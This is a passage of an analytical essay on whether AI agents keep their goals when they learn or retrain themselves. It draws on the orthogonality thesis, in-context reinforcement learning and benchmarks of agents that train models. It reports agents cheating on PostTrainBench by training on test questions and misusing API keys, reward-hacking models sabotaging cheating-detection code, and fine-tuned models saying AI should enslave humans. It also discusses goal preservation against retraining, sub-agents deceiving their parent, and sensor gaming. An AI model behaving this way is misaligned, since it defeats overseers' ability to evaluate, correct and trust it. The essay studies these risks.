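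One could defend the models because the problem's description already states what the program should do, so a model with the goal of writing a correct program would have reason to ignore a score that contradicted it. That explains why upside-down scores did little harm, but not why performance stayed about the same when the researchers shuffled the middle lines of the earlier programs. The shuffling result suggests that the model was using the programs' general form more than their content. Kwon and colleagues didn't test very large models or models trained specifically to learn from rewards in their context.

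Together, the two experiments suggest that part of the learning happens outside the network. In the best context-only arrangement that Mirtaheri and colleagues tried, a program put only attempts that had passed the benchmark's checks into the context. If the checks had selected for something else, the program would have kept other attempts, and a network that copies its context would have produced attempts like those. The network and the program together could then pass the causal test even if the network alone responded little to reward.

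A direct version of the test uses a bandit whose payoffs change. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports giving such a task to Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. One slot machine paid 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the researchers swapped the rates at trial 50. On average, Centaur's preference for the machine that first paid more weakened only slightly, and in some runs it showed no sign of adjusting. Since its parameters were fixed throughout, any adjustment had to come from the record of payoffs in its context.

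Training can make a network much better at this. A network that chooses a machine without any input can only follow one habit, so if the payoffs swap after training, it will keep pulling the wrong machine. A network that receives its past pulls and payoffs as input, and has trained through many swaps, can learn to change machines after a few losses with its parameters frozen. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this principle to language models by training them on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack. A model played the same puzzle three times in a row and earned reward for each success, so it could benefit from using its early tries to gather information. They then froze the model and tested it on two games it had not trained on, maze navigation and the code-breaking game Mastermind.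 Their version of Qwen3-14B performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Lin and colleagues explicitly treat an online reinforcement learning algorithm as a mapping from histories to action probabilities, and they train a network to compute such a mapping once its parameters are frozen. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that this is possible in theory. It proves that, for particular parameter values, a simplified language-model architecture that writes out its answer step by step carries out temporal-difference learning on the data in its context. This standard algorithm repeatedly corrects a prediction of future reward using the next reward and the next prediction. The network's predictions improve just as a learner's would, while its parameters stay fixed.

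So a frozen network can pass the causal test. But the test is whether the system would adopt a different policy, so the result depends on what counts as a policy, much as it did for continual learning. If the bandit learner's policy is its whole table, the learner fails, because changing the machines never changes the table. If its possible policies are "always left" and "always right", it passes, because it adopts a different one when the payoffs change.

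### What the choice of line leaves unchanged

We can describe the bandit learner as either one fixed policy or a search among simple policies, and the choice is a convention. Some facts about a system are the same under either description.

Whether a system can be described as a policy that includes learning depends partly on which data reach it. AlphaZero's training run can be described as a policy only if its input includes the record of its self-play games. The finished chess network receives a board position and nothing about how its earlier games ended, so no redescription can make it respond differently after losing its last hundred games. The training run and the finished network are functions with different inputs, and engineers choose which one to build when they decide what data to feed the system.

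Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, offer a way to measure this. An agent's plasticity is the amount that its observations can influence its actions. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, write the definition as

𝔓(λ, E) = max over e in E of I(O → A)

where E is a set of environments, O is a stretch of observations and A is a stretch of the agent's actions. I counts how many bits the observations contribute to the actions, beyond what earlier actions already determine. Suppose the left machine pays half the time. The bandit learner's first payoff then settles its second pull, left after a win and right after a loss, which is one bit of influence. For a player who always pulls left the figure is zero. Neither number depends on a choice of base behaviours, or on whether the learner stores its experience in parameters, in a text file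 or in two running estimates.

The measure depends on which environments are in E and on what counts as an observation. It also doesn't capture whether the influence does any good, since a player who left every machine that paid and stayed with every machine that didn't would have one bit too. It separates systems that respond to experience from systems that don't, but it can't be used to identify what they are trying to achieve.

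Another such fact is who does the computation, and when. The developer does the training computation before release, while a network that reads its own history has to process that history each time it acts. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up relevant past experience and adjusts a frozen model's choices as it runs, at less than a thirtieth of the cost of methods that retrain the model.

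Learning stored in the context and learning stored in the parameters also differ in how long they last. The context has limited room, so Mirtaheri and colleagues had to either discard the oldest records or stop adding new ones, and clearing the records returns the model to its original state. A change to the parameters stays without taking up context, though an update that helps one task can damage others. In the contrasting-beliefs experiments on o3, the researchers put the beliefs into the parameters, so each copy kept them in every later conversation. If they had put the same documents in a prompt, the beliefs would have disappeared once the prompt was removed.

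A memory outside the network can persist as well. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) describes a classifier whose parameters never change after its initial training. It learns new categories from a growing store of labelled examples, which it reads each time it answers. A copy of the network without the store would know nothing of the new categories. Anyone counting agents would have to decide whether the store is part of this one, but that decision would not change where the knowledge is or what happens if someone deletes it.

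How well such arrangements work depends on the kind of change they must adapt to. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares methods that alter prompts, compress context or update parameters. Compressing context saved computation but did little for learning new tasks. Online reinforcement learning adapted best to changing facts, although noisy rewards could mislead it. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) uses "plasticity" differently from Abel and colleagues, to mean how efficiently an agent turns experience into lasting gains on tasks held back for testing. The gains varied widely between models and didn't always carry over fully to harder tasks.

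### When the line matters in deployment

Developers usually train a system, freeze it, and release it into a world that keeps changing. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that many of them are wrong to stop the learning at release. In its view, the best agents never stop learning in deployments where the system can't fully master its environment but still receives a reward signal it could learn from, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggestion. The paper exempts problems a system can solve completely, such as checkers, where a fixed program plays perfectly.

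The paper shows the difference with a small experiment in which a program has to swing a rod upright and keep it there. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers froze a copy of the program and compared it with the original, which went on learning. In the ordinary version of the task, the later copies did as well as the original. In another version, the joint slowly rusted, so moving the rod took more and more force. The frozen copies got worse because they had never learned to push that hard, while the original kept adjusting.

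The frozen copies' failure depends on what they could observe. Each received the rod's position and speed but no record of how the rod had responded to earlier pushes. A frozen network that received such a record, and had trained on rods with varying amounts of friction, might have worked out that the joint was stiff. Behdin and colleagues accept that in-context learning can count as a continual learning rule, but they leave open whether a limited context gives an agent enough information to explore and to work out which actions led to a reward.

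Commercial systems are larger examples. Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handled more than 400 million requests a day in 2025. Its developers collected users' reactions and released a newly trained version within about two hours. The system then showed 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Lyft let its system for matching drivers to passengers update itself from the results of its own matches, and attributed more than $30 million a year in extra revenue to the change.

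Behdin and colleagues concede that a company that freezes its system and retrains it whenever performance drops is also following a learning rule, since the whole cycle maps a history to a policy. Formally, periodic retraining and continual learning both search a set of policies. The researchers think the important difference is what triggers the update. In ordinary retraining, people notice the decline, decide how to respond and start the training. In the arrangement the researchers recommend, the agent decides when and how to update based on what it has observed. By that standard Cursor Tab is a doubtful example, because the company's own pipeline trains and releases each version.

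This difference matters for safety because when people retrain a system, they can test the new version before anyone uses it and keep the old one if the new one behaves badly. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed system isn't safe either, since it gets worse as the world changes. For systems that update themselves, they recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy. Lyft ran extensive experiments, switching between the old and new systems, before it released its own everywhere. These precautions are reasonable for matching drivers to passengers, where a bad update costs some money and someone can reverse it, but they are weaker for a system that could do serious harm between one check and the next.

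Freezing the parameters doesn't remove the problem if the system keeps a memory. Developers may test a model with an empty context and then release it to users who give it months of records. Under the formal description the system has not changed, because the table had rows for those histories from the beginning. But the developers could test only a tiny share of the rows, and the ones that matter to a user after six months are unlikely to be among them.

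## The agent that retrains itself on its own subgoals

Behdin and colleagues want a deployed system to decide for itself when to learn. A self-retraining agent also decides what to learn and why. Take again the paperclip maker that has to negotiate with a steel supplier. It runs its factory well in pursuit of its final goal G, more paperclips, but it bargains badly because nobody ever trained it to. It could then do the following:

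1. Notice the missing skill. The agent sees that it is paying too much for steel, and works out that its own bargaining is the cause and not, say, a shortage.
2. State the skill as a subgoal. It might settle on buying steel cheaply while keeping the supplier.
3. Build a training objective. It needs a score for each attempt, such as the price it reaches in practice negotiations with a simulated supplier.
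4. Spend computation. It trains its own parameters, or a separate network that it can call on, until the score stops rising.
5. Check the result against G. It tests whether the factory makes more paperclips with the new skill than without it.
6. Put the skill to use. It hands its negotiations to the trained part and keeps an eye on the results.

If every step works, the agent can become good at whatever G requires without anyone preparing it for each task in advance. It has to start with G, some computation and enough general ability to carry out the six steps. If G later requires chemistry or tax law, the agent can repeat the steps to learn them. It won't become good at everything, since a paperclip maker has no reason to learn to write sonnets unless they would help it make paperclips. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't require the agent to be good at everything.

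For the system that is good at A and poor at B, B is therefore only a training objective, and G stays the final goal throughout. When the agent was the learner, it was hard to say whether the engineers who start training runs were part of it. Here the agent starts the runs itself, so the engineers are outside it. Whether a run is worth doing depends on how often the agent will need the skill.

### Subgoals and final goals

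An agent that learns to bargain only for the sake of paperclips may have to compete with agents that value bargaining for its own sake. One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that the second kind would always win. More generally, the objection holds that agents that want resources as an end would beat agents that gather them as a means, so every capable agent left would want resources for their own sake.

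Yudkowsky replies in Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*. He writes U₀ for the number of paperclips and W₁, W₂, W₃ and so on for a chain of subgoals. W₁ is getting matter under control, W₂ is exploring the universe for matter, and W₃ is building interstellar probes. Much further down the chain, W₂₀ is laying the next 20 sets of rails for a cart of titanium, and W₂₅ is moving a controller upward. The agent must reach each subgoal without spoiling the goals above it. Getting matter under control by any means is a broader target, W₁′, and W₁ is the part of that target where the expected number of paperclips, E[U₀ | W₁], is high.

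An agent that hoarded matter for its own sake would have W₁ at the top of its chain and would still have to do everything below it, such as designing probes and laying rails, without letting one job wreck another. Most of the thinking goes into those jobs, so checking them against one more goal at the top adds little. If all 25 links took equal effort, an extra one would add 4 percent. Yudkowsky thinks any competent agent can already do this checking, because nobody can win at Go, or even walk across a room, without making many small plans fit together.

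He also points to chess programs. Programmers could have built them out of competing agents that bid for the right to move, with one always protecting the queen and another always fighting for the centre. This has not been the most efficient way to play. The best programs look for the move that makes winning most likely, and protect the queen when doing so helps.

Yudkowsky then supposes that checking every subgoal against a complicated final goal takes 5 percent more computation. An agent with that goal should still do the checking, because the alternative that saves computation is a subagent that hoards resources and never gives them back. An agent choosing well by the standard of U₀ would therefore never build a subagent that simply maximises something else.

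The argument is convincing for a planner, which can check its higher goals whenever a choice might affect them. Training can remove that check. A negotiating network made of learned heuristics doesn't refer to G when it makes an offer, so the condition that separates W from W′ must already be in its parameters, and it will be there only if it affected the score in training. A network trained on price alone has learned to get cheap steel whether or not the supplier ever delivers again. So B may be nearly as easy to pursue as G, but the agent may still struggle to find a version of B that serves G when the trained part no longer uses G.

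Yudkowsky partly anticipates this. He says an agent can lay rails without worrying about what the titanium is for, as long as its options don't include building an independent superintelligence that only wants to lay rails. If they do, the agent has to check the distant consequences. Training a new part of itself on a subgoal is a smaller version of that option.

### What the agent can measure

Step 3 needs a score for every attempt, perhaps millions of times, and the agent can compute each score only from what it observes. According to Arbital, Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some tractable goals can stay stable in a powerful AI with limited computation, although this isn't his leading hypothesis. Goals might be limited in this way because the agent can adequately supervise its internal retraining only on direct functions of its sense data.

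Suppose the paperclip maker trains a part of itself to run the warehouse, and scores it by the number of paperclips that a camera counts there. The part could raise the count by storing more paperclips or by propping a photograph of paperclips in front of the camera. If the agent's final goal is paperclips, it has to look for tricks like this every time it trains anything. It wouldn't have to if it had a sensory goal, such as a high camera count, because the photograph would achieve that goal. The agent would therefore need less work to keep a sensory goal over many rounds of retraining.

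If Christiano's hypothesis is right, agents that began with other goals might end up like AIXI-tl, caring only about their sense data, because their original goals wouldn't survive retraining. He doesn't find this reassuring, since he thinks human values are much more likely than paperclips to be among the goals that don't survive.

The problem is milder for some skills than for others. The rules of chess give the exact result of every practice game, and a simulation records what a simulated supplier agreed to. It is much harder to score whether the agent treated a real supplier fairly. An agent can also arrange its feedback more carefully. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a scheme by Everitt and colleagues in which the feedback about one state of the world comes from other states, so a corrupted state isn't the source of its own feedback. The paperclip maker could,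 for instance, weigh the lorries as they leave. The scales may be harder to fool than the camera, but their readings are still sense data.

### Parts with goals of their own

Demski and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly study agents that are part of the world they act on, unlike AIXI, which stands outside its world. An embedded agent consists of parts that it can alter, and those parts can work against each other. In one of their examples, an agent that wants to save the world spends much of its time on the subgoal of making money. If it creates a sub-agent that wants only money, the sub-agent may suggest plans that seem harmless but would destroy the world to make more money.

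They also imagine an agent that builds houses and has a subsystem for stairs. The subsystem should care about stairs only as parts of houses. But if it has the whole goal of building houses, the agent now contains a second house-builder and its problem is no smaller. If the subsystem has only part of that goal, it may have reason to convince the rest of the system that it has done its job instead of doing it. For example, a negotiator that the agent scores on the agreed price might accept a huge delivery charge in return for a low price.

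Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this might not be very difficult for subgoals that an AI sets up explicitly, if it knows how to delegate reliably. Buying steel cheaply is one such subgoal. But an agent trains a network because it can't write the skill down itself, so it has to search a vast space of possible networks for one that scores well. The network it finds may be an optimiser with its own objective, which they call a mesa-optimiser. A search for something that makes pizza might turn up something that enjoys kneading dough, because the two objectives only had to agree on the examples the search checked.

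Step 5 is supposed to catch such mismatches, but testing has limits. Demski and Garrabrant ask how one could find a program that only ever prints 1 by running programs without understanding their code. Some programs print 1 for a long time and then print 0. The longest such delay among programs of a given length grows faster with that length than any computable function. In the worst case, then, no testing schedule that the agent could compute beforehand would be long enough. This result is about arbitrary programs. It is more worrying when the agent trains broadly capable parts than when it trains a network that sees only offers and prices, because such a network has few ways to tell a test from a real negotiation.

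Demski and Garrabrant warn against designs that work only while an agent's subsystems are about equally powerful. If the negotiator became better at persuasion than the rest of the agent was at judging arguments, the agent would have little reason to trust the negotiator's account of its own performance.

Some critics of the strong form argue that many proposed AI designs seem vulnerable to rogue subprocesses like these, which they call optimisation daemons. The designs typically divide an agent into a part for beliefs and a part for values. With enough computation, a search within the belief part could find a subprocess that has different values and outcompetes the system around it. The critics infer that if any design does keep the goal separate, it will look very different from these simple ones. They think of intelligence and goals as oblique to each other, meaning that an agent's values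 shift as it becomes more intelligent, but different agents don't all arrive at the same values.

One reply is that an agent could develop defences against daemons, rather like an immune system. If it then let daemons take over, it would do so knowingly, presumably because something close to its values would still win. This reply assumes that someone can design such defences, but the failure of some naive designs is only weak evidence that every design would fail.

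Christiano describes an intermediate possibility, where the defences work but reduce efficiency. An agent might need constant effort to stop its internal processes from optimising for their own spread, and an agent with simple values could save that effort by letting its internals drift. He uses a toy model to judge how much the lost efficiency would matter. Two projects race each other, the productivity of each varies randomly by a typical factor of two, and one has a 5 percent handicap. The handicapped project still wins about 48 percent of the time. Christiano calls this regrettable but far from catastrophic, though the handicap would matter more with more competitors or over a longer race.

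### Training that changes more than it should

Training can also change the rest of the agent if the new skill and the old ones share parameters. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. It gave harmful answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions, while the original model never did. Another copy, trained on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose such as a computer security class, didn't show the effect, so the apparent motive behind the code mattered as well as the code itself.

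In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar spread from a more ordinary cause, which was that models had learned to cheat on realistic coding tasks during reinforcement learning. When they asked one such model to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the spread. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could restore a model that narrow training had made broadly harmful.

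An agent that retrains itself could easily change its own values by accident. A flawed score for bargaining might reward deceit, which might then spread to other tasks. The agent would miss the change if it tested only the new skill. The remedies are encouraging, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and an agent whose values have shifted may not consider the shift a problem. Training a separate network for the new skill protects the rest of the agent's parameters, but that network has to learn general abilities the agent already has.

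### Staying devoted to G

Arbital illustrates the usual argument for goal preservation with Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, because he expects people would die if he took it. A sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would refuse to become benevolent for the same kind of reason, since it would then make fewer paperclips. It would presumably also refuse any training run it expected to weaken its interest in paperclips.

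The argument covers only the changes an agent foresees, and the spread of harmful behaviour from insecure code would have been hard to foresee. It also depends on which values the agent uses to judge the future. Let V₀ be the agent's present values, Vₜ its values at a later time t, and sₜ the state of the world at t. An agent might judge every future state by its present values and maximise the sum of V₀(sₜ), or judge each state by the values it will hold at the time and maximise the sum of Vₜ(sₜ).

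Suppose an agent that values paperclips could undergo a training run that would make it value staples instead. It would make 100 paperclips without the run or 1,000 staples with it. Judged by V₀, the agent's present values, the run reduces the total from 100 to 0, so the agent refuses. Judged by Vₜ, the values it holds at each time, the run raises the total from 100 to 1,000, so the agent accepts. Neither choice is a mistake in reasoning, so goal preservation doesn't follow from rationality alone. People mostly seem to judge the future by their present values, which is one reason AI systems trained on human text and behaviour may do so too.

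Yudkowsky concedes that the thesis could fail on goal preservation. The strong form allows no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself, and he counts only the search for external actions that achieve external goals as part of the goal's difficulty. An agent may also have to work out how to keep pursuing its goal, or what kind of successor would want the same thing. He accepts that the thesis would be contradicted if this were especially hard for any goal other than kindness to all sapient life. He could have avoided the problem by counting this work as part of the goal's difficulty, but he wants the thesis to be "empirically-true-in-practice" and not true by definition.

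Under this test, the spread of bad habits from narrow training might not favour one goal over another, since it could disrupt a paperclip maker and a benevolent agent alike. Christiano's concern about sense data threatens the thesis much more because it makes some goals harder to keep than others.

Yudkowsky's evidence that there is no such special difficulty comes from work on tiling agents, which are formal models of agents that build successors with the same goal. By early 2017, researchers had described tiling agents that could reason about themselves and keep any utility function. Their computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size n takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, one of size 10 takes about 10³⁰⁸, so these agents could never run. Yudkowsky argues that critics must now claim that such a procedure can become practical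 for some goals but not for others. The challenge is reasonable, but Christiano's objection to the argument from unbounded agents also applies to these designs, so they don't settle the question.

Learning can also change the concepts that a goal uses. People state goals in terms of ordinary objects, and an agent that learns more physics may stop describing the world in those terms. For example, a paperclip maximiser that learned that static electricity can hold papers together would have to decide whether a charged scrap of plastic counted as a paperclip. People face a similar problem when they learn physics and then wonder whether free will or morality still makes sense. Critics who regard intelligence and goals as oblique infer that as an agent becomes more intelligent, its concepts change and its goals change with them. The agent would translate its old goal into its new concepts, but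 the translation is exact only if the new theory adds detail to the old one without contradicting it. Relativity contradicts parts of Newton's physics, so a goal stated in Newtonian terms might not translate exactly.

One reply is that there may be a general method for carrying values from one set of concepts to another. Researchers have had little success finding one, but that is weak evidence that none exists. Another reply is that for any coherent goal stated in fairly accurate concepts, some path of learning should still lead to a very intelligent agent with that goal. If so, the weak form of the thesis still holds, because it requires only one such agent. The critics mainly target the strong form, and nobody can say how much the objection weakens it. One guess is that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, which would make them almost the same thing, and another is that they are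 about 60 degrees apart, but nobody has defined what the angle measures.

How much self-retraining affects an agent's goal probably depends on the goal and on what the agent learns. Learning to bargain should not change its concept of a paperclip, but a goal such as human welfare relies on concepts that much of its learning could change.

### Systems that carry out some of the steps

Language models can already produce their own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. The system fine-tunes the model on this list, then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. The model's accuracy is the reward for writing the list, so reinforcement learning teaches it to write material that it learns from well. Accuracy rose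 from 33.5 to 47.0 percent, higher than with material written by GPT-4.1.

In another experiment, a small model received a few examples of a visual puzzle and chose how to train on them. It could rotate or flip the examples to get more data, and it could set the speed and length of the training. After reinforcement learning, 72.5 percent of its training plans led to the right answer, compared with 20 percent before. The test had only eight puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. They also chose the passages, the questions and the reward, so the model never had to decide that it lacked a skill.

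Agents that train other models do more of the work themselves. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a language model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, a benchmark to improve on, and ten hours on one GPU. The agents had to find data and write the training code. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 percent, while the developers' instruction-tuned versions reached 51.1 percent. Some agents did better on narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, where Google's version scored 67 percent.

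Some of the agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded. They raised the score without doing the job, much as the stair-building subsystem might. Others found API keys and used them without permission to generate training data. The researchers used a language model as a judge to detect training on test questions and swapped models, and they gave flagged runs the untrained model's score. An agent that delegates training to a part of itself would also need a judge like this.

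Better tools raised the scores somewhat. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provided ready-made operations for planning, preparing data, training, evaluation and keeping records. With these, GPT-5.4 averaged 26.94 on the same benchmark, compared with 23.21 with only a command line.

By October 2026, agents with more time and computation had matched a developer's work on a small model. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 eight GPUs each and told them to raise Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six tasks, including mathematics, code and general knowledge. The agents could use public data but couldn't call on other models as teachers. In 104 hours they raised the score from 15.9 to 67.3, while the developer's instruction-tuned version scored 66.5. On a hidden set of similar tasks, the score rose from 9.2 to 48.2, against 47.9 for the developer's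 version. The effort cost about $11,800, of which 9 percent was for the agents' own computation.

One episode resembles the first few steps of the procedure. An agent found that its model fell into repetitive loops when it always chose the most likely next word, as most of the tests required. Reinforcement learning wasn't fixing this because the model wrote its practice answers with some randomness, so they rarely looped. The agent had the model always choose the most likely word in a quarter of its practice answers, and rebuilt the set of practice problems. The next version scored 57.3, up from 49.7.

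The agents also retested 23 of their best candidates rather than rely on a single good result, and 19 had scored higher the first time than they did on average later. They were less careful with their data, catching mistakes in format and length but rarely checking whether the answers were correct. All four built on the same public data collection within the first hour and later dropped the few alternatives they tried. Their success was also uneven. In measurements made during the campaign, the developer's version was ahead by 3.7 points when Zhou and colleagues left out the task of carrying out several actions in sequence.

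This is still some way from self-retraining. The agents trained a small separate model towards a score that people had chosen, and they didn't control the evaluator. They had no final goal of their own to pass on, so the experiment is evidence about whether agents can build and run training, but it doesn't test whether a goal would persist through it.

More varied research is harder for AI models. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, tested 13 models on 45 AI research tasks and measured how much of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score each one closed. Raising a success rate from 11 to 74 percent, for example, closes 63 of the 89 missing points, or 71 percent of the gap. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 percent on average. No model averaged more than 6.2 percent on pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from raw text. Owen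 (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early results on another test, InnovationEval, that AI can't yet automate AI R&D.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much agents speed up the company's own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents finished 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the gain may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models.

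Checking on a run is part of step 4. Deciding what is worth training, which belongs to steps 1 and 2, takes more judgment, and OpenAI's researchers complained in interviews about their agents' research judgment. The company sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra for the study, and the researchers credited those ideas to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pre-training.

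## What counts as pursuing a goal efficiently under each answer

An agent that trains itself uses resources to learn a skill before the skill is useful. Whether the agent pursues its goal efficiently therefore depends partly on whether those resources are counted. The definition of efficiency that Yudkowsky uses in discussing the orthogonality thesis does not include them.

### Instrumental efficiency

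Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as instrumentally efficient, relative to an observer and within a domain, if its strategy always achieves at least as much expected utility, by the agent's own utility function, as the best strategy the observer can think of. Most people should regard a modern chess program as efficient relative to themselves. If the program makes a move that looks silly to a casual player, the player should conclude that it is better than it looks. A grandmaster with hours to think needn't draw that conclusion.

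Few agents are efficient relative to everyone, though a perfect noughts-and-crosses player is. Companies aren't. For example, a company's share price often rises when it fires a chief executive, because many investors have known for years that keeping that person was a mistake.

Yudkowsky uses instrumental efficiency to answer a common objection to the thesis, which is that an AI that cares only about paperclips would have no interest in electromagnetism, so more curious agents would overtake it. He replies on Arbital that anyone who makes this objection is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does, by studying some electromagnetism. An instrumentally efficient agent would also know this and would study electromagnetism.

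The reply assumes that the agent can study. A trained system with fixed parameters might work out that electromagnetism would help, but it could learn only as much as fits in its context. The definition compares the strategies available to the agent, and these differ among the three candidates for "the agent". Suppose the AlphaZero chess program now has to get a knight to a corner. If the agent is the trained program, its options are chess moves, and an observer who spots a quicker route for the knight has shown that it isn't efficient at this goal. If the agent can retrain itself, it could also train for two hours before playing, and the observer may notice that it should have done so.

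How efficient a learner seems depends largely on what the observer knows. The bandit learner pulled the left machine first because its estimates for the two machines were equal. An observer who knows that only the right machine pays can see that this was a mistake, but one who knows no more than the learner did could not have suggested a better choice.

Under this definition, a system's past also doesn't affect how efficient it is. Two chess programs that always play the same moves are equally efficient, even if one took nine hours to train and the other took nine years.

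Christiano objected in the comments that superiority in every respect is enough for many interesting effects of AI but necessary for almost none of them. One reply was that the concept is still a short answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something a human could easily improve on. Both points seem right. But the definition only sorts agents into efficient and not efficient, and comparing the three candidates requires a measure of how efficient each one is.

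### A measure for each answer

For the trained system, the natural quantity is the value it achieves on a goal G at a given running budget, meaning the computation it may use for each decision. This is close to a property that Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call bounded optimality. They were dissatisfied with definitions of rationality that ignore time. A chess program can be rational in the sense that it would eventually choose the right move, and take 10⁵⁰ times too long to do so. They ask instead which program is the best one for the machine that has to run it:

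l* = arg max over l in L(M) of V(l, M, E)

Here L(M) is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V is the value that program l achieves on that machine in environment E. The maximum is over finished programs. The formula doesn't depend on how long it took to find l*, so it describes a trained system and leaves out its training.

For the learner, efficiency is measured by the value it achieves on G after a given training budget, from a common start. The common start is hard to specify because built-in knowledge can stand in for learning. Chollet suggests testing only tasks that require the knowledge people are apparently born with, which covers lasting objects, objects that are agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. He would exclude chess because some people have practised it. By that standard, a chess network and an untrained network that both start learning Go don't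 have a common start, and someone has to decide whether to count the chess training as a head start or as part of the budget.

For the self-retraining agent, efficiency is the value it achieves over a horizon, minus the resources it spends on training and running. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1971 of maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs", and the economist Herbert Simon made a similar proposal in 1976. Good and Simon both seem to have had single decisions in mind, but Russell and Subramanian point out that for a single decision, working out how much to deliberate can use more resources than it saves. Judging a program by everything it does in its lifetime avoids this problem. Training especially needs to be judged this way, since hardly any single decision would justify it.

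### When retraining pays

An example with invented numbers shows how the measures differ. Suppose the paperclip maker can negotiate with suppliers by planning, which uses 50 units of computation per deal, or by training a negotiating network, which uses 10,000 units for training and then 1 unit per deal. Either way, each deal is worth 200 units to the agent.

Over n deals, planning uses 50n units and training uses 10,000 + n. Training uses fewer units in total from the 205th deal on, when 49n first exceeds 10,000.

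| Deals | Cost of planning each one | Cost of training first | Net value, planning | Net value, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 10,100 | 15,000 | 9,900 |
| 205 | 10,250 | 10,205 | 30,750 | 30,795 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 11,000 | 150,000 | 189,000 |

If efficiency is measured by net value over a horizon, the agent should plan if it expects 100 deals and train if it expects 1,000. The other two measures can rank the same options differently. With a running budget of 10 units per deal, the trained network gets its 200 units and the planner can't negotiate at all, even if there are only a few deals. With a training budget of 5,000 units, the network is unfinished, and the planner, which needs no training, does better even over a million deals.

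The number of deals needed to make training worthwhile depends on the assumptions. If the network's deals are worth 190 units instead of 200, it gains 39 units per deal over planning, and training becomes worthwhile at the 257th deal. If the deals are still worth 200 units but training takes a fiftieth of the resources, as it did for self-play Go in Wu's work, training would use 200 units and become worthwhile at the fifth deal.

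An agent often won't know how many deals are coming. It can then use a rule that computer scientists know from the problem of whether to rent or buy skis. It plans each of the first 204 deals, which uses about as many units as training would, and trains only if another deal comes. If there are 204 deals or fewer, this uses the fewest units possible. The worst case is 205 deals, when the agent uses 20,201 units and training at the start would have used 10,205. So the agent never uses more than about twice the minimum.

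### Changing a goal and starting with a different one

Suppose that for each of two goals, A and B, training takes 10,000 units, as before, and each decision takes 1 unit after training or 50 units by planning. Someone switches an agent trained for A to B and asks for 1,000 decisions. The agent can retrain, which takes 11,000 units including the decisions, or plan, which takes 50,000. A specialist trained for B from the beginning would use 1,000, so the switched agent uses at least 10,000 more.

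The second comparison has two untrained agents, one with goal A and one with goal B. Each trains for its own goal and then makes 1,000 decisions, using 11,000 units in total, so having B instead of A takes no extra units. The extra units in the first comparison come from changing the goal of a single system, so that comparison bears on orthogonality at runtime. The thesis concerns orthogonality in design, so the second comparison is the relevant one.

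The penalty for switching can be smaller when training for A has already taught the agent much of what B requires. Retraining might then take 4,000 units and be worthwhile from the 82nd decision onward, while an untrained agent would still need 10,000 units. So the same A-trained system looks handicapped or advantaged depending on whether it is compared with a B specialist or an untrained agent.

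Comparing two specialists also has a weakness, because goals differ in difficulty. AlphaZero took far longer to learn Go than chess, but nobody would say that this shows a bias against agents that want to win at Go. The thought experiment about aliens who pay for paperclips avoids this problem by keeping the task the same. One agent makes paperclips because it wants them, and the other because it wants the payment. Both must learn the skill from scratch. If the first agent needed 15,000 units of training and the second 10,000, the extra 5,000 could only come from having paperclips as a final goal, and the strong form of the thesis would be in doubt.

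### Whether training is part of the goal's difficulty

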